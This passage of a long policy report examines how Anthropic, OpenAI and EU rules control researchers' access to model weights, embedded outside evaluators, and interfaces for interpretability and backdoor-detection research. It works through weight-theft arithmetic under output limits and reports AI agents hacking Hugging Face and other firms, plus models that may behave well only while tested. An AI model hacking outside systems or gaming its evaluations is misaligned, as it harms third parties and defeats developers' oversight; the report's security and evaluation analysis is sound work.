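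Two-party control limits who gets access and for how long, but not what they do with it. If the researcher who studies flattery gets permission to run a training script that can read the weights and send files elsewhere, she has raw access until the permission expires. The second person sees only her stated reason, which a thief could also give.

Anthropic's other main control is an output limit, which it calls preliminary. It doesn't publish the rate. RAND wanted a limit so low that a theft would take years, whereas Anthropic mainly wants a theft to take long enough for its security team to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

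That could allow a much looser limit. If Claude's weights took up 1.56 terabytes, like the files of Moonshot AI's K3, and the team needed a day to react, a cap of 1.8 megabytes a second would let a thief copy only a tenth of the model in that time. That rate is about 16,000 times as fast as RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour. Few honest researchers would notice the cap, but a thief whose traffic looked normal could copy the whole model in ten days. Anthropic expects to tighten its cap over time, and says it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

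Anthropic has also planned something closer to a mediated interface. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of future safeguards, which is still on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One was to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". The May 2025 report doesn't mention this tooling, but it doesn't list every control. Garçon, the company's older interpretability system, runs arbitrary code.

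Published evidence indicates that some Anthropic staff have temporary direct access to model weights, with approval and monitoring, and that the company does an unknown share of its research through internal tools.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. It now publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and *Risk Reports* on its deployed models. Its summaries of the changes since the rewrite don't mention researchers' access to weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about when Anthropic may release a model. If he is right, outsiders can't assume that every control from 2025 is still a condition of release.

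### The insiders that ASL-3 left out

The ASL-3 security standard classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. A *basic* insider has no access to systems that process model weights and can't request any. A *sophisticated* insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state from the standard's scope.

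Anyone who can request access to the weights under two-party control is therefore out of scope by definition, including the flattery researcher if she can make such a request. Two-party control and monitoring still apply to her, but the standard doesn't require them to be good enough to stop her. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it acknowledged that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

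Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic broadened the exclusion in the same month it activated ASL-3 and called the revision minor.

Critics doubted that the exclusion was minor, because Anthropic hadn't explained what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers every machine where staff can work on a model without going through a trusted interface, the exclusion could apply to a large fraction of the technical staff, but it applies to only a few people if nearly everyone uses such an interface.

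They also questioned whether a company that leaves these people out can claim to be well protected against organised criminals, who are in scope and could take over an insider's account. Two-party control partly addresses this, because the criminals would also have to deceive a second person or take over that person's account. It works less well if the second person routinely approves requests that look like ordinary research.

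A separate dispute concerns the cloud companies whose computers run Claude. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing providers. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, but Habryka thought it probably couldn't withstand one at a company that hosts its weights.

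According to Habryka's post, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied briefly that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Habryka took this to mean that Anthropic counts the providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope. But an Anthropic employee in the discussion thought that people at a provider who can physically reach the machines, but have no authorised access to the weights, are still in scope. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details.

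The wording partly supports both readings. The definitions are in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests that people at other companies aren't insiders at all. But the definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems, which a provider's staff may have. One rough estimate in the discussion was that the broad reading covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

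Whether a provider's staff could take the weights is harder to judge. ASL-3 requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own operators can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in this design. Habryka's side replied that a skilled team with unlimited physical access to the hardware could still access the weights while a chip was using them. This reply has some support, since RAND and the draft SL5 standard both treat physical attacks on AI chips as a serious weakness.

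### OpenAI: from approvals to isolated workloads

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described similar approvals a year before Anthropic's report. A service called AccessManager handled staff requests. Access to storage that held sensitive weights needed approval from several people and expired after a set time. GPT-4 suggested suitable permissions to each user, so that people wouldn't ask for broad ones out of convenience.

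OpenAI's research jobs could send data only to approved internet addresses. The approved list didn't limit how much data they could send, so as far as the published design shows, a thief who managed to use an approved address could have sent a whole model to it. OpenAI also wanted researchers to have enough access to the underlying computers to work quickly, and it allowed exceptions to its rules if other controls made up for them. This design gave researchers raw access, with approvals and monitoring.

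OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its current account for regulators, states that only authorised staff have "interface access" to the parameters (weights) of unreleased models. OpenAI limits the rate of this access and monitors it. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing data by default.

OpenAI's description could fit a mediated interface, but it could also fit a cluster where a researcher runs her own script, if the cluster had a login, a log and some limit on traffic. OpenAI doesn't say what the interface lets a researcher do, or whether the rate limit applies to requests or to data.

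OpenAI changed its research systems again in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents hacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped running its leading models in research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It now requires stronger sandboxes for model-written code, and it has designed its networks so that one compromised job can't reach the internet by itself. It has also reduced *standing privileges*, meaning permissions that people or programs hold all the time.

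These changes mainly protect other systems from the models. They should also make weights harder to steal, especially for an agent working under a researcher's account, but OpenAI doesn't say whether fewer researchers can now read the weights.

The episode gives some idea of how much time and computing power retrofitting security takes. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August many jobs involving its forthcoming model Astra had yet to move to the new environments. It prioritized safety and alignment work in the move. Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A developer that moved its researchers from raw access to an interface all at once might face similar delays.

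### What the EU code asks for

OpenAI's statements about interface access closely follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*.

One part of the security appendix deals with interfaces to unreleased parameters. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu has four objectives, each with a measure for reaching it:

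| Objective | Measure in the code | What OpenAI's framework says |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unnecessary access | Authorise only the people and software that need access, and check the list at least every six months | Authorised staff only, with regular reviews |
| Find flaws and leaks | Have a security team review each interface thoroughly, or use strict automated reviews | General security testing, with no mention of reviewing each interface |
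| Make theft harder | Harden interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output | Limited rate and monitoring |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and stolen accounts | Limit the number of people with access that isn't hardened | Screening, training and monitoring, with no mention of a limit on numbers |

These measures combine reviewed software and limited output, the ideas behind RAND's interfaces A and B. They treat raw access as an exception that a developer should limit to a small number of people. If the flattery researcher loads weights into her own script on an ordinary cluster, she presumably counts towards that number.

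But the code sets no quotas like RAND's, so a developer could limit unhardened access to 500 people and say it had followed the code. The code also sets no figure for output. Signatories may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as their models become more capable.

Other parts of the appendix cover the weights themselves. Developers keep a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They run background checks on people who might get read or write access, periodically test their staff's integrity, and put sandboxes around models so that a model can't copy itself out.

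Each signatory of the EU code must name the attackers it defends against, including insiders. Unlike ASL-3, the code doesn't divide insiders into basic and sophisticated. This should make it harder for Anthropic, which signed the code, to leave out everyone who can request access, though each developer can set its own security goal.

The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and this large exemption may matter more as open models improve. K3 came close to the leading closed models on some tests in July 2026, so its release probably exempted many older or smaller closed models. The exemption makes sense for preventing misuse, since a thief gains little from a model worse than K3. It also lets developers keep giving researchers direct access to the weights of exempt models.

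### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Moonshot AI aren't on the list.

By signing the EU code, Google committed its AI company, Google DeepMind, to the same objectives for interfaces and insiders. The signature doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's researchers use a mediated interface or have monitored raw access to model weights.

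The law behind the code is binding and requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

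The Commission can't fine a company solely for giving too many researchers raw access to model weights. Developers can comply with the Act without following the code, so the Commission would have to show that the company's security as a whole was inadequate. A signatory that ignored the code's measures would find it harder to defend itself.

The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from AI developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity and that the EU's technology commissioner didn't say which companies received them.

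Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by October the AI Office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, though lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. The investigation concerns what the models did, so it may not cover who can read their weights.

### Evidence that the controls work

Almost everything public about these controls comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also has several standard security certifications, and 5.2% of its staff work in security and related jobs. OpenAI had an outside consultancy try to break into its research environment.

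This is better than no outside scrutiny, but a certificate shows only that a company runs a recognised security programme, not whether a researcher with approved access could take the weights. Neither company's report gives the results of its break-in tests. Anthropic's report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so in May 2025 some people or systems could still get around the controls.

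Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI deliberately withholds the details of how it detects theft, which would help a thief avoid detection. Other facts would presumably help a thief much less, and none of the documents from Anthropic or OpenAI gives them:

- the number of people who can read the weights, or who can request permission to
- the number who can run their own code beside the weights
- the share of fine-tuning and interpretability research that goes through an interface
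- the amount of data that may leave in a day
- the number of exceptions to the controls
- whether testers with an ordinary researcher's access have tried to steal a model, and how far they got.

The AI Office may know more than the public, because signatories have to give it a report on their security measures when they put a model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report has to explain how the measures meet the developer's security goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's study. But the code doesn't specifically require a count of the people who still have raw access to the weights, so the Office may not have that number unless it asks.

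## Interfaces for researchers outside the company

Outside researchers mostly study closed models by sending them text and reading the replies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that even evaluators whom developers invite to test a model have usually worked this way. These evaluators query a checkpoint through an API (application programming interface), the kind of connection that customers' programs use.

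An interface that keeps weights from a developer's own staff could also serve a visiting academic. Developers would have to take access away from their employees, whereas outsiders start with almost none and developers have to decide what to add. Outsiders also have a worry that employees don't, because many of them are there to check on the company that runs the interface.

### Nineteen forms of access

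What an interface should add depends on what researchers need. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) seems to be the first systematic account of those needs. Bucknall and Trager analysed published safety research to see which kinds of access researchers had used, and interviewed AI researchers about how access affected their work. They wanted to find the least access that would still let people do the research.

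They divide access into 19 forms in five groups. Most of these forms are already available somewhere, though mainly for open-weight models:

| Group | Examples | Where researchers can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Replies, logits, a choice of method for picking the next token | Ordinary customer services, in part |
| Fine-tuning | Training by example, with a custom loss or by reinforcement learning | Tinker |
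| Inspecting | Reading weights, activations and gradients | NDIF |
| Modifying | Overwriting weights or activations, inserting new functions | NDIF, for activations |
| Background | Training data, snapshots from training, related models, facts about the architecture | Whatever the developer publishes |

The access researchers need varies greatly between fields. People who measure what a model can do often need only to sample from it, preferably after fine-tuning it for the purpose. Interpretability researchers often have to read and change a model's internals. Some interviewees had dropped lines of research because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in models they couldn't access.

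Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a "research API" for trusted outsiders with relevant projects. A university researcher who studies flattery shows what its main features would be for:

- **Logits and control over sampling.** She could see that a model nearly flattered someone, even if the reply it finally gave was honest.
- **Stable versions.** The developer would keep the old model available, so a new release wouldn't ruin a study halfway through.
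- **Fine-tuning.** She could test whether a few thousand honest replies remove the habit, and the developer would tell her how its training procedure works.
- **Model families.** With several sizes of the same model, she could check whether flattery increases with size.
- **Information about the model.** She would know which model she was using, how large it was and what data had gone into it. Without this, she might establish that it flatters people but have no way to work out why.

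The list includes nothing for reading or changing activations, although Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability is one of the fields that most need better access. Their interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for judging a model's safety, but disagreed about how attainable such methods were. Deferring these functions was reasonable in 2023, but it is less so now that Goodfire has steered a trillion-weight model through its internals. NNsight can be seen as answering the call for a research API while also supplying the missing functions, but NDIF offers them only for open models.

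### What could go wrong

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has studied the same problem from a security perspective. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops and consultations with individual experts. These involved 39 people in total, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI companies. The project was supported by Google, whose own models are tested by outside evaluators.

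The framework covers seven risks. The explanations in brackets are brief paraphrases:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction (rebuilding a model's abilities without taking its weights, as in distillation)
- model manipulation (tampering with the model or its data)
- jailbreaks and other ways around safety measures
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise (someone else getting hold of an evaluator's login)
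- access persistence (access that continues when it should have ended).

Hurel and colleagues give each of these risks an indicative severity rating for each of six types of access: queries, model internals, configuration, training and evaluation data, the tools around the model, and the computers that run it. They then match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

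The controls follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on time. If the flattery researcher wanted to train a probe on a closed model, for example, she might get an account that let her record activations at three agreed layers and expired after six weeks. A thief who stole her password could record activations only at those layers, for a few weeks at most. The expiry date would matter more for outsiders than for staff, because a company is more likely to notice an employee leaving than a university project ending.

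The framework also sorts access into three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level can send queries and read the answers. The middle level adds logits, the model's unedited reasoning, fine-tuning and a selection of activations. The top level gives evaluators everything, including the weights.

These levels are too coarse for judging a mediated interface. An interface could let researchers record activations at any layer without giving them the weights, which is more access than the middle level allows but much less than the top one. The table of access types has a similar problem, because it lists reading activations and reading weights in the same row, although stealing a model is much harder with activations alone. If people call both "white-box access", a developer may refuse a request for activations because it sounds like a request for the model.

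### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring evaluators into their offices. The main argument for this is that outside testing used to happen too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, when a model may already have been working inside the company for months. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers, says such a test couldn't have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

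The first attempts were small. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

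The heads of both companies then promised more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

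The term "employee-like" is vague about access to the model itself. An Anthropic employee might only chat with Claude, record its activations through an internal tool, or get temporary permission to read its weights. Risk assessors could do much of their work by reading documents and testing behaviour, so an outside researcher with the same access as them wouldn't necessarily be able to see activations or fine-tune the model.

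OpenAI was more specific on 16 November, when it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave.

| Assessor | Question | Access named in the terms |
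|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data and records, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misaligned behaviour? | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
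| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |

### Activations for one assessor in four

Only Goodfire's terms clearly include a model's internals, which must mean at least its activations. No access in the table includes fine-tuning or a copy of the weights, though the word "checkpoint" leaves some doubt, because access to one could mean having the weights file. For METR it means sampling, so OpenAI runs the checkpoint and METR reads the output. Apollo's terms mention checkpoints, tools and computing power for its tests but don't specify what Apollo may do with them.

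METR gets a better version of the access evaluators had before, with earlier checkpoints and far more background information. Goodfire gets something like the access of an interpretability researcher on OpenAI's staff, but its work is the least like an outside check. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

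Relying on sampling alone is a weakness for the questions Apollo and METR are asking. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends, and its activations might reveal this when its replies don't. Experiments comparing auditors with different kinds of access help show how much this limitation matters.

Evaluators work largely on the developer's premises and equipment. OpenAI's protocol calls for a secure on-site environment. Transluce says OpenAI is providing devices and workspace and paying for the computing, while Transluce can run some of its own software on the models. As with RAND's isolated room, the evaluators go to where the model is. Charnock and colleagues consider this an advantage because a company can protect sensitive systems better in its own building than on a remote evaluator's laptop.

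Output limits hardly hinder such work, since even RAND's slowest connection would send the text of a 100-page report in about an hour. But the report could reveal training methods, so someone has to read it before it is sent.

Working on site limits who can take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's people. A few specialist organisations can work under these conditions, but most academics can't and would still need the remote research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed. The university researcher can study flattery inside Llama through NDIF, but the November agreements don't help her do the same with GPT-6.2.

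An interface built for employees could also make it safer to give outside researchers access. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. If those employees have raw access to the weights, matching it means trusting more people with the model. The developer can open further accounts at much less risk if employees work through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

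### Can evaluators trust the interface?

A developer that runs the interface controls what its evaluators measure. It can watch their tests, refuse them access, or give them a different model from the one they think they are studying. The last can happen without dishonesty, for example if an engineer updates the model or leaves a safety filter on without telling anyone. The noise that RAND suggests adding to outputs at SL4 could also mislead an evaluator.

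For a released model, evaluators can check whether the research interface serves the same model as the customer service by comparing their outputs. In the toy model from the start, one training step raised the probability of "milk" from 25% to 40%. If an evaluator asked the original model for the next word 100 times, it would choose "milk" about 25 times, give or take four or five. A count near 40 would be strong evidence that someone had changed the model. If the interface showed probabilities, a single query might be enough. Real models' outputs also vary a little with the hardware, so an evaluator would need to allow for small differences.

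The comparison doesn't work for a model that only the company uses, but *attestation* could help. A chip with confidential computing can sign a statement of which software it has loaded. If the statement also included a fingerprint of the weights (a short number calculated from the whole file, which would almost certainly change if any weight did), evaluators could confirm that they had tested the same model in the first week and the last. To confirm that OpenAI's own staff were using that model, they would need matching statements from the servers that staff use. Confidential computing is also weak against physical tampering, which worries security teams. It would worry evaluators too, because the developer has the chips in its own building.

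In Apollo's agreement, attestation means formal confirmation by OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This gives readers a useful warning, but OpenAI still decides which statements to confirm.

A complete log of queries and answers could settle whether an evaluator misread a result or the service changed. It also helps to catch anyone using the evaluation to steal the model. But if the developer keeps the log, it can see what the evaluators are looking for and might train the next model to pass those tests. Evaluators could save some tests for a surprise check at the end, or have a third organisation hold part of the log. Either would make it harder for the developer to spot an attempted theft while it was happening.

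Charnock and colleagues list several ways to protect a developer's secrets during an assessment, such as supervising evaluators and limiting what they take off site. These measures are sensible, but each also gives the developer more control over the people checking it.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff to understand what they are looking at. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work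 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### What evaluators may publish

The companies respond to concerns about independence mainly by letting evaluators publish their findings and describe the restrictions they worked under. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for non-public information to be redacted, but in Apollo's case it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

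OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, one of seven principles for outside assessors that it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests don't measure what it says they do.

METR's work at Anthropic gives an early indication of how such rights operate in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic made no redactions. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under newer terms that let it disclose whether Anthropic had made any redactions and whether findings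 depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The difference probably has more to do with what METR saw than with Anthropic's attitude. The earlier review drew only on a written report, while the later one examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it redacted the later review to remove confidential information that could help other developers catch up. Deeper access will probably lead to more such redactions, because the most informative evidence is often also the most valuable to a competitor.

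METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. That requires a lot of trust, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Transluce has a stricter limit. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a serious problem in an unreleased model, but the public would not learn of the problem from Transluce's report.

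Publication rights also can't prevent a developer from ending the arrangement. A central objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a September 2026 blog post by Gyges, is that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

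Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and facilities. Such rules reduce the incentive to please the company, but an evaluator whose research depends on access still has an incentive to keep it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

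People often compare embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have a legal right to be in the bank. AI evaluators are only beginning to get something similar. Charnock and colleagues mention an Illinois law that requires large AI developers to commission an independent audit every year. The EU's code of practice goes further on access to models. Hurel and colleagues explain that its signatories agree to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internal components where appropriate. The code doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer that offered only sampling could argue it had done enough.

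## Research that the interfaces cannot support

Almost any interface is enough for an evaluator who only needs a model's answers, but not for a researcher who wants to examine the weights directly. Most research falls in between. The table compares RAND's three designs on nine kinds of research. The reviewed functions include services like Tinker and anything else a security team could plausibly approve, such as a function for recording activations. The marks are judgements based on how the designs work.

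"Supported" means a researcher can develop new versions of the work as well as repeat a finished method. Everyone who uses the isolated room has to travel there and work without the internet, so "at a cost" in the last column means a difficulty beyond these.

| Research | Reviewed functions | Output-limited code | Isolated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Supported | Supported | At a cost |
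| Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning | Supported | Supported | At a cost |
| Probes and steering | At a cost | Supported | Supported |
| Training sparse autoencoders | At a cost | Supported | At a cost |
| Circuit tracing | At a cost | Supported | Supported |
| Analysis of the weight matrices themselves | Unsupported | At a cost | Supported |
| Pruning, quantisation and merging | At a cost | Supported | Supported |
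| New architectures and optimisers | Unsupported | At a cost | At a cost |
| Low-level performance engineering | Unsupported | At a cost | At a cost |

Working in the room adds difficulty mostly because a small isolated network may not have enough chips for a long training run or enough storage for an autoencoder's data. Behavioural tests are easy to run there unless they involve an AI agent using live websites.

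All three "unsupported" marks are in the first column, because researchers who depend on reviewed functions can only combine what the reviewers have approved. Researchers who can run any code alongside the weights can attempt almost anything.

Interfaces are poorly suited to research if the result would contain the weights, the output is too large, or nobody can describe the operation before the researcher tries it. Better engineering can usually solve the size problem and can make unplanned work easier, but it can't do much about results that contain the weights.

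### Results that contain the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried to break a model's weights into parts that each do one small job. They write each table of weights *W* as a sum:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one part, built from two lists of numbers, U and V. V picks out a pattern in the incoming activations, and U is what the part adds to the output when that pattern is present. Training adjusts the parts so that only a few matter for any given token and switching off any combination of the others changes the answer as little as possible.

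Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a small language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 tables of weights into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 stayed in use and about 205 mattered for a typical token. They could then trace how particular parts work together to close a bracket or choose a possessive pronoun.

A researcher couldn't take away a copy of the result, because the parts must add up to the original weights. The toy layer needs only two parts, one containing the three weights on the first activation and one containing the three on the second, so anyone who has both parts has all six weights. In the real experiment, the parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, and the tables they describe contain about 28 million. With every part switched on, the rebuilt model's error on new text was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original.

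A researcher working under an output limit could still run the method and study the parts on the server. She could export a description of what she found, or a few of the parts, since none has more than 3,840 numbers. But she would have to do all her browsing through the server, and the limit would have to prevent her from collecting all the parts a few at a time.

Circuit tracing has a milder version of this problem. It follows how a model's internal features influence one another and, through them, the model's answer. It often uses *transcoders*, small networks that imitate the model's layers but are easier to read. A full set of transcoders is therefore a rough copy of those layers and should stay on the server. The diagram of influences for a single sentence is small, so a reviewed function could return it. However, a researcher who wanted to change how the tracing works would have to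 wait for a new function.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning deletes weights that contribute little. An output limit hardly hinders research on either, because the smaller model can stay on the server and only its test scores have to leave. However, a researcher's script for shrinking a model does the same thing a thief would do before stealing it. Whenever the developer's own researchers find a better way to compress the weights, a thief could copy them out faster, so the developer has to tighten the limit.

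Merging is easier to support. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for the same model separately and merged them by adding their weights. Tinker has no function for averaging two sets of weights, which would hinder work like this, but a developer could easily add one that combines two models and keeps the result on the server.

### Finding out what a fine-tune changed

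Some methods read every weight but return very little. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for what fine-tuning has taught a model by subtracting the original weights from the new ones. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the difference into parts of the same two-list form and sorts them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the strength of the strongest part, v₁ is the pattern it responds to and u₁ is what it adds. The adapter trained to make the toy layer output "milk" has only one such part. Its u₁ is proportional to −0.28 for "tea", 0.30 for "milk" and −0.02 for "sand", so someone who saw only those three numbers could guess the purpose of the training.

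Zhong and Raghunathan needed no training data. They tested models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase in the prompt switches on. They looked for activations that lined up unusually well with the strongest directions, and caught 93–100% of backdoor uses in nine set-ups, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs. Detection was less consistent in models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, ranging from 36% to 95% of questions about it.

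In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and the researchers checked how high it placed a word related to the hidden behaviour. The best weight-based method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

In one experiment, a model wrote about whales when its prompt contained a secret phrase. The best weight-based method ranked a whale word first out of about 72,600 candidates, and so did a simple comparison of the model's output probabilities. The researchers then trained a version of the model to leave no trace of whales in ordinary text. For this version, the weight-based method still ranked a whale word first, but the output comparison ranked it 8,582nd. The best activation-based method ranked a whale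 word second for the original model and 368th for the new version.

Other changes hid a backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the rest, so an auditor who wants to catch backdoors hidden either way would need several forms of access, not just the weights. The experiments used only one model, with four billion weights, and Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. They don't claim to have built a complete detector.

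A developer could offer a finished method like this as a reviewed function that returns the top ten words for each layer. Even the directions themselves are fairly small. With 40 directions per layer, a model with 100 layers of width 10,000 would need

40 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 80 megabytes.

The function would need a firm cap on how many directions it returns, because anyone with the complete list, including the strengths and patterns, could reconstruct the whole table. This research is still marked "unsupported" because researchers can't improve the method through a fixed function. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared seven methods and several variants, many of which differ by a single step. If they had been limited to reviewed functions, they might have had to wait for a security review of each method and variant.

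### Large outputs and unplanned steps

The best method in that comparison also needs a *lens*, a table for each layer that estimates how a change there would affect the model's final output. For a model as wide and deep as Moonshot AI's K3, the lens would take up

7,168 × 7,168 × 93 × 2 bytes ≈ 9.6 gigabytes.

At RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month, a researcher would need almost ten months to download it. But she can leave it on the server, as she can with an autoencoder's activations. The server can then apply the lens and send her only the words.

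Researchers may not want the full output. Sheshadri and colleagues gave AI agents several tools for reading a model's internals and found the raw readings too long and noisy for the agents to use. The researchers had to filter the readings in several stages, which a developer could do on the server.

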